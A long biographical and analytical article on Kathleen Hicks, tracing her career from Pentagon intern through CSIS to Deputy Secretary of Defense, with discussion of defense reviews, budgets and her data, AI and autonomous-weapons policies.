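# Kathleen Hicks: career as defense strategist, CSIS scholar and Deputy Secretary of Defense

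## How did Kathleen Hicks rise from Pentagon intern to senior policy official?

Kathleen Hicks is an American defense strategist who served as the 35th US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking post in the Department of Defense (DoD), from February 2021 to January 2025. She was the first woman the Senate confirmed to the post. She entered the Pentagon as a management intern in 1993 and over the next three decades moved between government and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She spent years studying how the department sets its strategy and why attempts to reform it fail before she had the authority to act on what she had written.

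The secretary of defense, a civilian, answers to the president and directs both the armed forces and the department's civilian workforce. The deputy runs the department day to day, which, according to Breaking Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks*, includes managing the defense budget. Both rely on the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), a mainly civilian staff that helps the secretary direct the military services and set policy and budgets. OSD's policy office, led by an under secretary, drafts the defense strategy and reviews the military's contingency plans. Hicks spent her government career in the policy office until 2013.

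Hicks was a career official in OSD until 2006 and a political appointee there from 2009. Career civil servants, whose top tier is the Senior Executive Service, keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. Political appointees are chosen by each administration and usually leave with it, and the most senior need Senate confirmation.

### Thirteen years in the civil service

Hicks earned a bachelor's degree in history and politics from Mount Holyoke College in 1991 and a master's from the University of Maryland in 1993. She started in the Office of the Secretary of Defense after defending her master's thesis, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks MPM ’93 Returns to SPP*. She entered through the Presidential Management Intern program, which recruits people with new graduate degrees into the federal government.

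Hicks gave the fullest account of the next thirteen years in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Dr. Kathleen H. Hicks* (2012), a written questionnaire that preceded her confirmation hearing. She listed posts across the policy office, including deputy director for resources and director for strategy. She worked on the 1997 and 2006 editions of the Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR), a review of strategy and forces that Congress then required every four years. She also wrote planning guidance to implement the 2001 QDR and the 1993 Bottom-Up Review, an earlier study of the forces the country needed after the Cold War. The secretary uses this internal guidance to tell the services how their programs and budgets should reflect the strategy in the public reviews.

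Her other main subject was homeland defense. As a director in the homeland defense office, she developed DoD's first Strategy for Homeland Defense and Civil Support, according to her 2012 official biography, *Principal Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* (U.S. Department of Defense). "Civil support" means military help to civilian authorities, for instance after an attack or a disaster. *Kathleen H. Hicks*, by the U.S. Department of Defense's historians, dates her entry into the Senior Executive Service to 2005, when she was both director for strategy and chief of staff of the QDR team on roles, missions and organizations.

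These sources are official biographies and a nominee's testimony, so they establish what Hicks was assigned to do, but not how much she contributed to any given document. They do show that she specialized in defense reviews. In *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Cohen (2018) counted a dozen major reviews over 25 years and gave the relatively closed circle of people who write them as one reason they change so little. By 2012 Hicks belonged to that circle, having worked on four reviews and on the follow-up to two more, and this experience made her an obvious choice to lead the next one.

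### Pentagon reform at CSIS, 2006–2009

Hicks left for CSIS in August 2006 as a senior fellow. By then, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had shown how poorly the government was set up to run occupied or collapsing countries, and two of her three main reports dealt with that problem. *Planning for Stability Operations* (2007), written with Eric Ridge, applied "capabilities-based" planning to the work of restoring order and services. This kind of planning starts from what forces must be able to do rather than from a particular enemy. *The Future of U.S. Civil Affairs Forces* (2009), written with Christine Wormuth and Ridge, was about the military units that deal with local populations and governments.

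*Invigorating Defense Governance*, published in March 2008, is the report that bears most on Hicks's later career. It was the last installment of a CSIS project called Beyond Goldwater-Nichols, named after the 1986 law that strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and clarified the chain of command to the military's regional commanders. Hicks examined why so many later reform proposals had come to nothing. She concluded that reformers had redrawn organization charts and invented faster processes without changing the incentives of individuals and offices, so the old behavior continued within the new structure.

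Her specific recommendations appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Make Governance a Routine*:

- The secretary should tie oversight of the department to fixed points in the political calendar, and use the QDR to set out a four-year agenda. The review should also be worth more than the time and staff it consumes.
- A new director for strategy, execution, and assessment should replace the director of program analysis and evaluation. The new official would run the QDR, draft the secretary's main guidance and build up independent civilian expertise in judging groups of related military capabilities.
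- The head of Joint Forces Command should speak for the future needs of the military as a whole, with a seat by law on the council that approves requirements for new weapons.
- The department's technology officials, including the director of defense research and engineering, should have more say in building the future force.

The proposed cure is in some tension with the diagnosis, since a new directorate and a new council seat are themselves changes to the organization chart. They could be defended as a way to shift incentives, because whoever both drafts the guidance and checks the results has a reason to make the guidance specific. Neither change happened in that form. In 2009 Congress turned the program analysis office into a new one for cost assessment and program evaluation, and in 2010 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced that he would close Joint Forces Command.

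### The dissertation

Hicks completed her PhD in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2010, while holding a senior government job. CSIS was still calling her "Ms. Hicks" when it published the governance report in 2008, and she returned to the Pentagon in February 2009. Some accounts say she left government to finish the doctorate. She may have intended to, but she had not finished it when she returned.

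In *Change agents*, Hicks (2010) asked why American leaders assign some national security missions to the military and others to civilian agencies. She compiled a set of such assignments made since the Second World War and examined decisions in which leaders chose one kind of agency over the other. She drew six possible explanations from research on civil-military relations, presidential and congressional politics, and how bureaucracies make decisions, then tested them against eight cases.

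In four of the cases the military got the job: governing defeated Germany, civil defense in 1961, spotting and tracking drug traffic by air and sea, and supporting the response to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident inside the United States. Civilians got it in the other four, which were the founding of NASA, the creation of civilian civil defense agencies after the Second World War, the training of foreign police, and the later transfer of civil defense from the Defense Department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

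Hicks concluded that the two most important considerations were how strongly civilian leaders felt that the mission mattered and what they thought it would mean to assign it permanently to a military or a civilian institution. Part of that meaning was the signal the choice would send abroad, whose strength depended on how effective the chosen agency was, or was believed to be, at home and in other countries. She found this consistent with political scientist David Mayhew's theory that politicians often choose policies for their symbolic value.

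NASA's founding illustrates the argument. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, many Americans saw it as a communist victory in a contest for the allegiance of nonaligned countries. Washington already believed the mission mattered. The military was the quick choice, and on February 7, 1958, the government concentrated its space work in a Defense Department agency, but only as an interim measure, as NASA's own history recounts in *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*. President Eisenhower had asked whether space should not be "dedicated to the peaceful uses of mankind", and he had already turned to his science advisers, led by James Killian of MIT. Congress passed the law creating a civilian agency that summer, and NASA opened in October. In Hicks's terms, leaders cared intensely about the mission and also about what putting a general in charge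 of it would signify. A civilian program let the United States present its rockets to neutral countries as science, provided the new agency looked able to catch up.

Congress or bureaucratic bargaining could explain NASA's creation just as well. The National Academy of Sciences had endorsed a civilian space establishment by November 1957. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson recommended an independent agency in January 1958, and by April members of Congress had introduced 29 bills and resolutions on how to organize the space effort. Killian later said the Bureau of the Budget had influenced the outcome.

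Eight cases are too few to decide between these accounts. Even if each of the six factors is simply present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The cases are also not independent, since three concern civil defense. Those three are still useful together because the same task went to civilians, then to the military, then back to civilians, so the nature of the task alone cannot explain where it ended up. A harder problem is that "how much leaders cared" is difficult to measure except through what they did, which is what the theory has to explain. The thesis is best read as a well-grounded hypothesis about symbolism in government, written by someone who had just spent years on one of its subjects, the military's role at home.

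### The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review

In February 2009, Hicks became deputy under secretary of defense for strategy, plans, and forces. She oversaw the policy office's guidance to the budget process and its review of military contingency plans. Her first large task was the 2010 QDR, which came less than a year after she had advised secretaries of defense, from CSIS, on the purpose of a QDR.

Senator Carl Levin said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations of Dr. Kathleen H. Hicks* (2012) that she had "helped lead" the effort, which is probably the fairest description. Official biographies credit her with leading it, but her superior, Michèle Flournoy, the under secretary for policy, was formally in charge. Four issue teams did the analysis, each with co-chairs from the policy office, the cost assessment office and the Joint Staff.

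The review's main decision was how to determine the size of the military. Since the 1990s, planners had sized it to fight two major wars at once. The 2001 QDR expanded this standard into a formula known as 1-4-2-1: defend the homeland, deter aggression in four regions, swiftly defeat it in two conflicts, and win one of those decisively. Hicks said in August 2009 that officials had found the formula too constricting, and that tighter budgets called for a more precise way to determine which forces the country needed. According to the U.S. Army's *Review drops two-war force size paradigm*, the published review instead asked the military to prepare for a wide range of contingencies. Planners tested forces against combinations of overlapping scenarios. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* reported that long stability operations and homeland defense now counted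 equally with major regional wars. The review put winning in Iraq and Afghanistan first and called for new investment against "anti-access" weapons, which could keep American forces out of a region.

In an interview four years later, E-International Relations' *Kathleen Hicks* (2014), she said no other QDR had planned forces for both the present and the longer term, as the 2010 review did. She credited Gates, who disliked the department's habit of prioritizing future wars over the one it was fighting.

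Outside analysts disagreed about the review. A commentator in CSIS's *The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review* called its force planning a significant advance because the department had tried out alternative forces and then stated openly which it would buy. Gunzinger and Thomas (2010), in *The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, thought the review had identified the right threats but lacked operational concepts, or accounts of how forces would achieve the objectives. Without those, they argued, nobody could say which capabilities should come first. The analyst Anthony Cordesman, cited in *The Last QDR?* (2010) in *Armed Forces Journal*, was harsher, saying the review had no real-world force plan, no multiyear budget plan and no measures of success.

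The praise and the criticism are compatible, because a list of forces to buy is more than earlier reviews had offered but still short of a costed plan for using them. Flournoy, the review's most senior manager, came to think that QDRs had not met Hicks's 2008 test that the review should be worth more than it costs. She told the Senate in 2015, in testimony that Cohen quotes, that QDRs tended to yield "a lovely coffee table book" listing everything that was important.

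### The 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance

Two years later the department revised its strategy again, outside the four-year cycle. President Obama had called for a review in April 2011, and that August the Budget Control Act required the department to cut $487 billion over ten years. On January 5, 2012, Obama announced the new strategy, *Sustaining U.S. Global Leadership*, usually known as the Defense Strategic Guidance. It called for a smaller, leaner force that would shift its focus toward the Asia-Pacific region while keeping a strong presence in the Middle East. The military would scale back its preparations for long occupations like those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

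Hicks told the Senate Armed Services Committee that she had actively helped conceive and write the strategy document, including its description of the expected security environment, list of key missions and ranking of the capabilities they required. In January 2012, she told the Pentagon Channel, the department's television service, that the strategy carried risk if another large, enduring ground war came along (Garamone, *People form Defense Strategy's centerpiece, official says*, 2012). The department's answer was "reversibility", a capacity to rebuild what it was cutting. She added that the strategy made sense under the existing cuts, but would not if sequestration, an automatic mechanism in the budget law, doubled them.

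Budget cuts seem to have influenced at least the timing of the 2012 defense strategy more than events abroad did. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing the January 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance (DSG)* (2013) records officials' position that the fiscal crisis had only made the review more urgent, and that the drawdowns in Iraq and Afghanistan would have forced a change anyway. Hicks said much the same, and also cited the Arab uprisings and Iran's behavior. This explanation has some merit, since American operations in Iraq had ended. But the 2010 review had put long stability operations on a par with regional wars, and the department demoted them less than two years later, in the same months in which it had to find $487 billion in savings. Cohen found the same pattern across the post–Cold War reviews, with budget cuts forcing decisions that events abroad seldom did.

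The Congressional Research Service (2012) raised different reservations within a week of the announcement. Congress had not mandated the review, which had taken place outside the usual frameworks, including the QDR. The guidance also stressed America's "unique global leadership role" without describing how large that role should be. The omission matters in a document meant to set priorities, because readers cannot tell whether the smaller force is big enough for the role without some idea of its scale.

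### Principal deputy, 2012–2013

Obama nominated Hicks that spring to be principal deputy under secretary of defense for policy, the second-ranking job in the policy office. At her April 26 hearing, she praised the members of the career civil service she had come from as "often unsung patriots". The senators were more concerned with Afghanistan, particularly a proposal to shrink the Afghan security forces from 352,000 to about 230,000 after 2014. The committee had also asked her in writing whether the Goldwater-Nichols Act needed changes, and she answered that it did not. That fits her 2008 argument that incentives matter more than structure, though a nominee had little to gain by proposing to rewrite a law the committee was proud of.

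The Senate confirmed her in May 2012, and she began advising the secretary on policy toward Asia, the Persian Gulf, Syria and Europe as well as on strategy. Sequestration took effect in March 2013, while she was helping to carry out the 2012 guidance, so the condition she had attached to that guidance was no longer met. She left in July 2013 and returned to CSIS. She later said in the E-International Relations interview that officials "neck deep" in the Middle East and Europe found it very hard to think about the long-term shift to Asia. She also repeated a saying attributed to Henry Kissinger, which she described as apocryphal, that people in government only unpack the suitcase of ideas they arrived with and have to leave to pack it again.

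## What did she argue at CSIS, and how did she return to government?

Hicks returned to CSIS in 2013 to direct its International Security Program, which studies defense policy, military forces and geopolitics. According to her biography in the Texas National Security Review, the program had more than fifty resident staff and a network of outside affiliates. She was also a senior vice president of CSIS and held its Henry A. Kissinger Chair. CSIS's president, John Hamre, had been deputy secretary of defense in the late 1990s.

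CSIS is a nonprofit funded by foundations, companies (including weapons makers), and U.S. and foreign governments. The Smith Richardson Foundation, a private grantmaker, paid for *Recalibrating U.S. Strategy Toward Russia* (2017), a study by Samp, Hicks and colleagues. CSIS's stated policy is that it takes no positions of its own and that conclusions belong to the authors. But in 2016 the New York Times reported that CSIS had promoted wider drone exports in meetings with officials while taking money from drone makers. CSIS denied that it lobbied, and Hamre defended its practice of bringing interested parties together to test ideas. The policy protects authors' conclusions, but sponsors can still influence which subjects a think tank studies.

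### A firmer line on Russia

Hicks and Lisa Sawyer Samp directed the Russia study, which took a year and came out two months after Donald Trump became president. Their team examined the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO's enlargement, Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, and the Russian interventions in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria. They concluded that Russia had become more willing to use force as its army and economy recovered. It favored small operations with limited goals, along with cyber intrusions and political influence campaigns, because these got results without a major war.

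The team thought the Western response had been too cautious. They wanted the United States to repair its own institutions and alliances, contest Russian moves more forcefully, and cooperate where interests overlapped, for example on arms control. To contest Russian moves, it could tighten sanctions on a predictable schedule, conduct proportional cyber operations against Russia, and put more American and allied forces in Europe. The team called this approach "escalate to negotiate", because the United States would apply pressure first in order to bargain later on better terms. They pointed out that Europe's NATO members together spent $300 billion a year on defense, more than four times Russia's budget. They also accepted some risk of escalation, whereas critics said the Obama administration, in which Hicks had served, had been too reluctant to take that risk.

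Other specialists started from different premises that winter. Rumer, Sokolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Illusions vs Reality*, judged that the relationship was broken and could not be repaired quickly or easily. Marten (2017), in *Reducing Tensions Between Russia and NATO*, made reducing tension the goal. The disagreement depends largely on whether Moscow would treat a firmer Western posture as a boundary or as a threat. Hicks and her co-authors gave evidence against their own position when they wrote that Moscow saw American strength as its own weakness. They answered that the West could do much more than it had without coming close to a conflict. They may have been right, but their six cases could show only how Russia had reacted to past Western moves, not how it would react to measures NATO had never tried. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 undercut their judgment that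 Moscow did not want a war, but it did not settle the disagreement, since those who had wanted more pressure and those who had wanted less could both claim that events had proved them right.

### How internationalist is Congress?

Any firm policy abroad needs political support at home, and a year later Hicks helped study whether Congress would provide it. McElhinny, Hicks and Lauter (2018), in *Beyond the water's edge*, combined case studies of recent foreign policy debates with detailed profiles of 50 members, chosen to represent the 535 in Congress. They sorted members by what each put first:

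- "Order-driven" members want the United States to lead and defend the existing international order.
- "Values-driven" members want it to promote human rights, democracy or religious values.
- "Limits-driven" members want to avoid foreign entanglements and keep costs down.

All three outlooks appeared in both parties, so the researchers saw room for bipartisan work on issues such as sanctions and foreign aid. *Congress, Trump, and Internationalism in U.S. Foreign Policy* (Tama, 2018), an admiring review by a political scientist, highlighted two less expected results. Many members believed their constituents supported engagement abroad, although earlier research had found that foreign policy elites generally underestimate how internationalist the public is. Relatively junior members, rather than committee chairs, were also behind many of the active initiatives.

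These attitudes do not necessarily give Congress power over foreign policy. The R Street Institute (2019) argued that Congress is often weak in this area, partly because its members have come to believe that the president should lead. Tama reported that scholars disagree, and he cited two cases in which Congress had constrained Trump. It had refused his proposal to cut the State Department's budget by a third and had restricted his ability to withdraw troops from South Korea. In both cases it could use its control over spending. Profiles of 50 members can show what legislators want, but a Congress full of internationalists may still defer to a president who acts quickly and alone.

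### Two commissions

Hicks also served on two commissions that Congress created to get an outside judgment of the Pentagon's plans. One, the National Commission on the Future of the Army, grew out of the National Guard's objection to an Army plan to move all of the Guard's Apache attack helicopters into the active force. In January 2016 the commission recommended a compromise that left four Apache battalions in the Guard. It also concluded that the country needed at least 980,000 soldiers across the active Army, the Guard and the Reserve.

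The National Defense Strategy Commission, which had six members from each party, evaluated the 2018 National Defense Strategy. That strategy had replaced the QDR as the department's main strategy document and made competition with China and Russia the first priority. In November 2018, the commission reported that American military superiority had eroded dangerously and that the United States might lose a war against China or Russia. It recommended that Congress increase the base defense budget by an average of 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation. It also found that civilian voices were "relatively muted" on central questions of defense policy, a concern Hicks raised again at her confirmation hearing.

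### Can the Pentagon spend less?

Less than two years later, in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Hicks (2020), in *Getting to Less*, asked how the department could save money. Much of the article explains why earlier attempts had failed. She described five habits:

- Officials cut research and development because fewer jobs depend on it than on production. The military pays for the cut a decade later, when it lacks the weapons that the research would have produced.
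- They postpone maintenance. Hicks partly blamed poor maintenance for an 80 percent rise in Marine Corps aviation accidents between 2013 and 2017.
- They trim headquarters staff, and the work passes to soldiers or contractors. Congress ordered $10 billion in administrative savings between 2015 and 2019, but the Pentagon could not show that it had achieved them.
- They assume that a mission will not arise. Her worst example was the George W. Bush administration's failure to plan for the occupation of Iraq.
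- They avoid cuts that would anger voters. The department estimated that it had 19 percent more capacity at its domestic bases than it needed, yet legislators would not risk closures in their own districts.

She also criticized two popular proposals. Trump wanted to bring troops home, but Hicks argued that host governments help pay for American forces on their soil and that moving those forces back would require new housing and training facilities. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to close the Overseas Contingency Operations account, a war fund outside the budget caps. Hicks replied that most of the account's money now went to other things, including forces in Europe and naval operations in the Indian Ocean.

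Hicks herself proposed rethinking the strategy, making the politically difficult efficiency cuts and investing in innovation. She estimated that the department could save $20 billion to $30 billion a year after some initial spending. That was about 3 to 4 percent of the $738 billion the country was due to spend on defense in fiscal year 2020.

An opinion article in Newsweek (2021), published three days after her confirmation hearing, contrasted this estimate with the commission's call for growth and questioned whether she had changed her mind. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the article implied, because the commissioners were estimating the cost of the 2018 strategy as written, while Hicks's savings depended partly on changing it. But they still differed on whether spending should rise or fall. A single year of growth at the commission's rate would have added between $22 billion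 and $37 billion to the 2020 budget, roughly as much as her reforms would eventually have saved. She also did not say which missions the country should give up, so nobody could judge whether the savings were worth the risk.

### The disputed transition

In November 2020, President-elect Joe Biden's staff put Hicks in charge of the agency review team that would examine the Department of Defense before the new administration took office. The team could not get formal access to the department until November 23, when the General Services Administration, which releases transition funds and facilities, recognized Biden as the apparent winner.

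Relations then broke down. On December 18, Acting Secretary of Defense Christopher Miller suspended the team's meetings with Pentagon officials until January. Miller said that both sides had agreed to a holiday pause, but Yohannes Abraham, the transition's executive director, said that they had not. Ten days later Biden publicly accused the department's political leaders of obstruction. Miller responded that the department had given 164 interviews with more than 400 officials and provided over 5,000 pages of documents. The Biden team's complaints covered the budget, the response to COVID-19 and plans for withdrawing from Afghanistan, according to The Hill's *Deputy Defense secretary nominee*. Miller's totals don't support a charge of blanket refusal, but they don't resolve those complaints either, because a department can hand over thousands of pages and still withhold the most important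 ones.

Hicks suggested at her confirmation hearing that the obstruction could delay the budget request for fiscal year 2022. The full request arrived late, at the end of May 2021, but new administrations usually miss the deadline for their first budget. Despite the obstruction, Hicks learned enough from the review to reach some conclusions. She told senators it had persuaded her that Cyber Command was not yet ready to separate from the National Security Agency, with which it shared a leader.

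### Nomination and confirmation

Biden announced on December 30 that he would nominate Hicks as deputy secretary. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned her for more than three hours on February 2, 2021, and she met little resistance, as Defense News reported in *How Kathleen Hicks will approach nukes, shipbuilding and the budget* (2021). Her former superior Robert Gates introduced her and praised her "mastery of bureaucratic black arts in the Pentagon". Senator James Inhofe, the Republican chairman, called her one of the 12 people who wrote the 2018 strategy. She replied that the commission's job had been to evaluate it.

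She put China first in her testimony, published in *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Honorable Kathleen H. Hicks* (2021). She called China "the pacing challenge of our time", meaning the rival against which the United States should measure its own forces. She said war was neither desirable nor inevitable, but agreed with Senator Roger Wicker that it was not inconceivable. She worried about China's growing navy and missile force and whether American ships could survive against them. A Navy plan from the Trump administration called for 405 crewed ships by 2051. She liked its emphasis on autonomy and dispersing forces, but noted that the plan itself indicated its numbers needed more analysis.

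Nuclear weapons took up more of the hearing than usual for a deputy. The new secretary, Lloyd Austin, had recused himself from matters involving Raytheon, a contractor on several nuclear programs, so Hicks was likely to make some of the decisions about those programs. She supported modernizing all three parts of the nuclear "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. When Senator Tom Cotton asked her to commit to fielding the new land-based missile on schedule, she declined to do so before seeing the program's condition. She also told him that a promise never to use nuclear weapons first was not necessarily in the country's interest. In her earlier written answers, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Kathleen Hicks* (2021), she had taken no position on such a promise and deferred to a future review.

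When Inhofe asked whether she still favored budget growth of 3 to 5 percent, she stood by it as a rule of thumb for the 2018 strategy. Asked in writing whether she wanted to cut the total budget, she answered that strategy should determine resources. She was more definite about why weak programs survive. A military service that gives up a system expects to lose part of its budget share, she said, so leaders should direct money to services that offer good ideas even against their own interests. She had made the same argument about incentives in 2008.

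In her written answers, she called the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, her "primary tool" for spreading AI through the department. She promised regular meetings with its leaders and measures to track progress. She also saw promise in pairing crewed aircraft with "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose in combat, and proposed more joint experiments so that troops would learn to trust autonomous systems. She wrote that more new technology had to cross the "valley of death", where promising projects fail for lack of money or a buyer. But when the committee asked whether she would buy fewer traditional ships and aircraft to pay for large numbers of cheaper systems, she said only that she would study the costs.

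Senators from both parties pressed her hardest on sexual assault in the military, an issue on which they had heard many nominees make promises. Hicks told Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that she was open to removing commanders from decisions about prosecution, a change Gillibrand had long sought.

The committee approved her by voice vote that Thursday, and the full Senate did the same on February 8. She took office the next day, the first woman the Senate had confirmed as deputy secretary. Senator Jeanne Shaheen had introduced her as the first woman who would serve in the position, but Christine Fox had been acting deputy, without Senate confirmation, from December 2013 to May 2014.

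## What did she do as Deputy Secretary of Defense?

Hicks was deputy secretary for four years. A standing delegation lets the deputy act for the secretary on everything except the few matters the law reserves to the secretary. In practice, a deputy exercises this authority through the budget, a few senior meetings and signed orders.

The budget is the most important part of the deputy's job. Every summer the military services send the Office of the Secretary of Defense their spending plans for the next five years. Its cost assessment office checks them against the defense strategy, and the deputy settles the disputes, often in the Deputy's Management Action Group, where senior civilian and military leaders meet. Congress receives the result early the next year and decides what to fund. The cycle normally takes two years, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks's 2026 history of Replicator,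 the drone program she announced in 2023. She wrote it with Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter. The cycle often takes longer because Congress passes its spending bills late and funds the department in the meantime through stopgap laws that largely freeze each budget line. By 2023, the department had spent nearly five of the previous twelve years under such laws.

Congress can also reject the Pentagon's plans. The first budget of Hicks's tenure, for fiscal year 2022, requested $112 billion for research and development, then a record, and proposed retiring older equipment, including 42 A-10 attack planes. Congress kept the A-10s and authorized about $25 billion more for defense than President Biden had requested. Hicks had described the same reluctance to make unpopular cuts in her 2020 article on saving money.

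Signed orders bind the services without a vote in Congress, but Hicks and Sherman called them "a double-edged sword". Circulating a draft to every affected office can take years and weaken it, though an office that has agreed to the text finds it harder to resist later. The two also described program managers who needed approval from a long line of officials, any of whom could block a decision but none of whom could approve it alone. A deputy secretary is one of the few people who can overrule those officials.

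### The Innovation Steering Group and RDER

Hicks created the Innovation Steering Group in March 2021 to get new technology from laboratories to troops faster. She said it was the first department-wide body at that level devoted to the subject, with members equal in rank to four-star generals. She had Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, map the offices a new technology must pass through and find where projects stalled. The map showed several of these "valleys of death": between basic and advanced research, between a prototype and a funded program, and between a funded program and production in useful numbers.

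The group listed more than 40 barriers to innovation, ranked them, and made a Senate-confirmed official responsible for each priority. Hicks and Sherman reported progress on the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, on the backlog of clearances for company staff, and on training for procurement officials. This approach was closer to her 2008 advice on reform than a new organization chart would have been, because it gave each official a reason to fix a specific problem. Still, when she met Space Force officers and technology companies in California in April 2022, after a year of this work, she noticed that the problems she was hearing about were all familiar and unsolved.

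A second effort, the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER), held a competition for experiments that would help the services fight together, and gave the winners priority in the 2024 and 2025 budget proposals. Of the first 23 projects that went through field tests, nine were mature enough to hand to the services for further development and production. One was a Marine Corps system of targeting cells, which RDER reportedly brought forward by five years. A third effort, the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, removed obstacles for selected service programs already under way and, according to the same account, saved them two to four years on average.

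These figures come from the official who ran the programs. A project that is ready for a service to take over may not have reached troops. The 39 percent transition rate also doesn't show how many of the nine would have advanced without RDER, or whether the other fourteen were useful failures. In July 2023, Senate appropriators wrote that the department already had ample authority to buy technology in innovative ways and had "underutilized" much of it. Hicks's advisers had also begun to doubt the value of removing barriers one at a time. That summer her senior adviser for innovation, Joy Shanaberger, urged her to concentrate on delivering one kind of weapon quickly, an idea that became Replicator.

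### Data first, then AI

Machine-learning systems need data, and the department's data sat in separate systems that often could not exchange it. Hicks issued five "data decrees" in *Creating Data Advantage* (May 5, 2021). They required offices to share data as a department-wide resource, list it in a common catalog, provide automated and machine-readable access, store it independently of any one vendor's hardware or software, and protect it to the standard of good industry practice. She also made Advana, an existing analytics platform, the common source of figures for the department's top leaders, including in the forums she chaired. This gave offices that wanted a hearing in those forums a reason to organize their data.

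Three weeks later, in *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), she reaffirmed five ethical principles that the previous administration had adopted in February 2020. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. She also set out six areas of work to put the principles into practice: governance, the trust of troops, the product life cycle, requirements for new systems, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce. A working council drawn from across the department had 150 days to write a final plan.

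In June, Hicks launched the AI and Data Acceleration initiative in *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021). It sent data specialists to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. The first teams were to arrive within 90 days, followed by AI experts by the end of the year. David Spirk, the chief data officer, and Radha Plumb, Hicks's chief of staff, came up with the idea. Hicks approved it and directed money to it.

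Hicks had set an October 2021 deadline for the responsible AI plan, but she did not sign it until June 2022. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided the six areas into 64 tasks, such as building testing tools, and assigned each to an office.

### A chief digital and AI officer

In December 2021, Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). She declared it open on February 1 in *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The office absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and Advana, and took over the chief data officer's staff. Its head reported directly to her. The law still required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks asked for draft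 legislation to change that.

Hicks wanted a charter defining the powers of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by June 1, 2022. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the charter was still a draft two years after that date. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policy. People elsewhere in the department were unsure what CDAO was responsible for. Hicks had created the office by memorandum in two months, but the charter went through the slow process she later described, and she had not resolved the delay more than two years after the office was created. The department has since issued the charter.

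*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Defense Department could not fully identify its AI workers or the posts that needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many AI workers it would need.

### Autonomous weapons and "human judgment"

In January 2023, Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) allows such weapons but requires developers to design them so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test them realistically against an adversary who adapts. The under secretaries for policy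 and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a covered weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before it reaches the field, from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. These include operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles, because a person may not have time to choose each target. The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber operations.

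Most of this was already policy. Hicks updated a 2012 directive, and Garamone (2023) described its core as unchanged in the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The new text added the 2020 ethical principles, a working group to advise on reviews, and a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. It also required a new review when a change in a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment takes it beyond its earlier approval. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the additions made a vague process clear enough for developers to follow but imposed no major new limits.

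Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, thought the directive's central standard was too flexible. The directive does not explain what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides, and senior officials can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The new version also dropped several references to "control". A Pentagon official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that removing it was cleaner.

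Flexibility is reasonable up to a point, because a ship's missile defenses and a drone searching for people in a city need different kinds of supervision. But a flexible standard limits anyone only if officials apply it strictly, and outsiders cannot check whether they do. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, and in 2023 officials declined to discuss individual weapons. Arguments over the terms have continued since Hicks left. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, and favored updating the definitions over replacing them.

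### Speed and responsibility

Hicks argued that safeguards need not slow the military down. "A trusted ecosystem not only enhances our military capabilities, but also builds confidence", she wrote in the responsible AI memorandum, naming troops and the public among those who needed to be confident. When she updated the weapons directive, she said it would help keep the United States "the global leader of not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety" (quoted in Edwards, 2023). She reasoned that commanders will not use a system they do not trust, so proper testing is part of getting it into service. This argument is persuasive for safeguards that make a system reliable, but weaker for those that would forbid something that works, such as a dependable weapon that selects human targets by itself. In such cases, the directive relies on the judgment of the reviewing officials.

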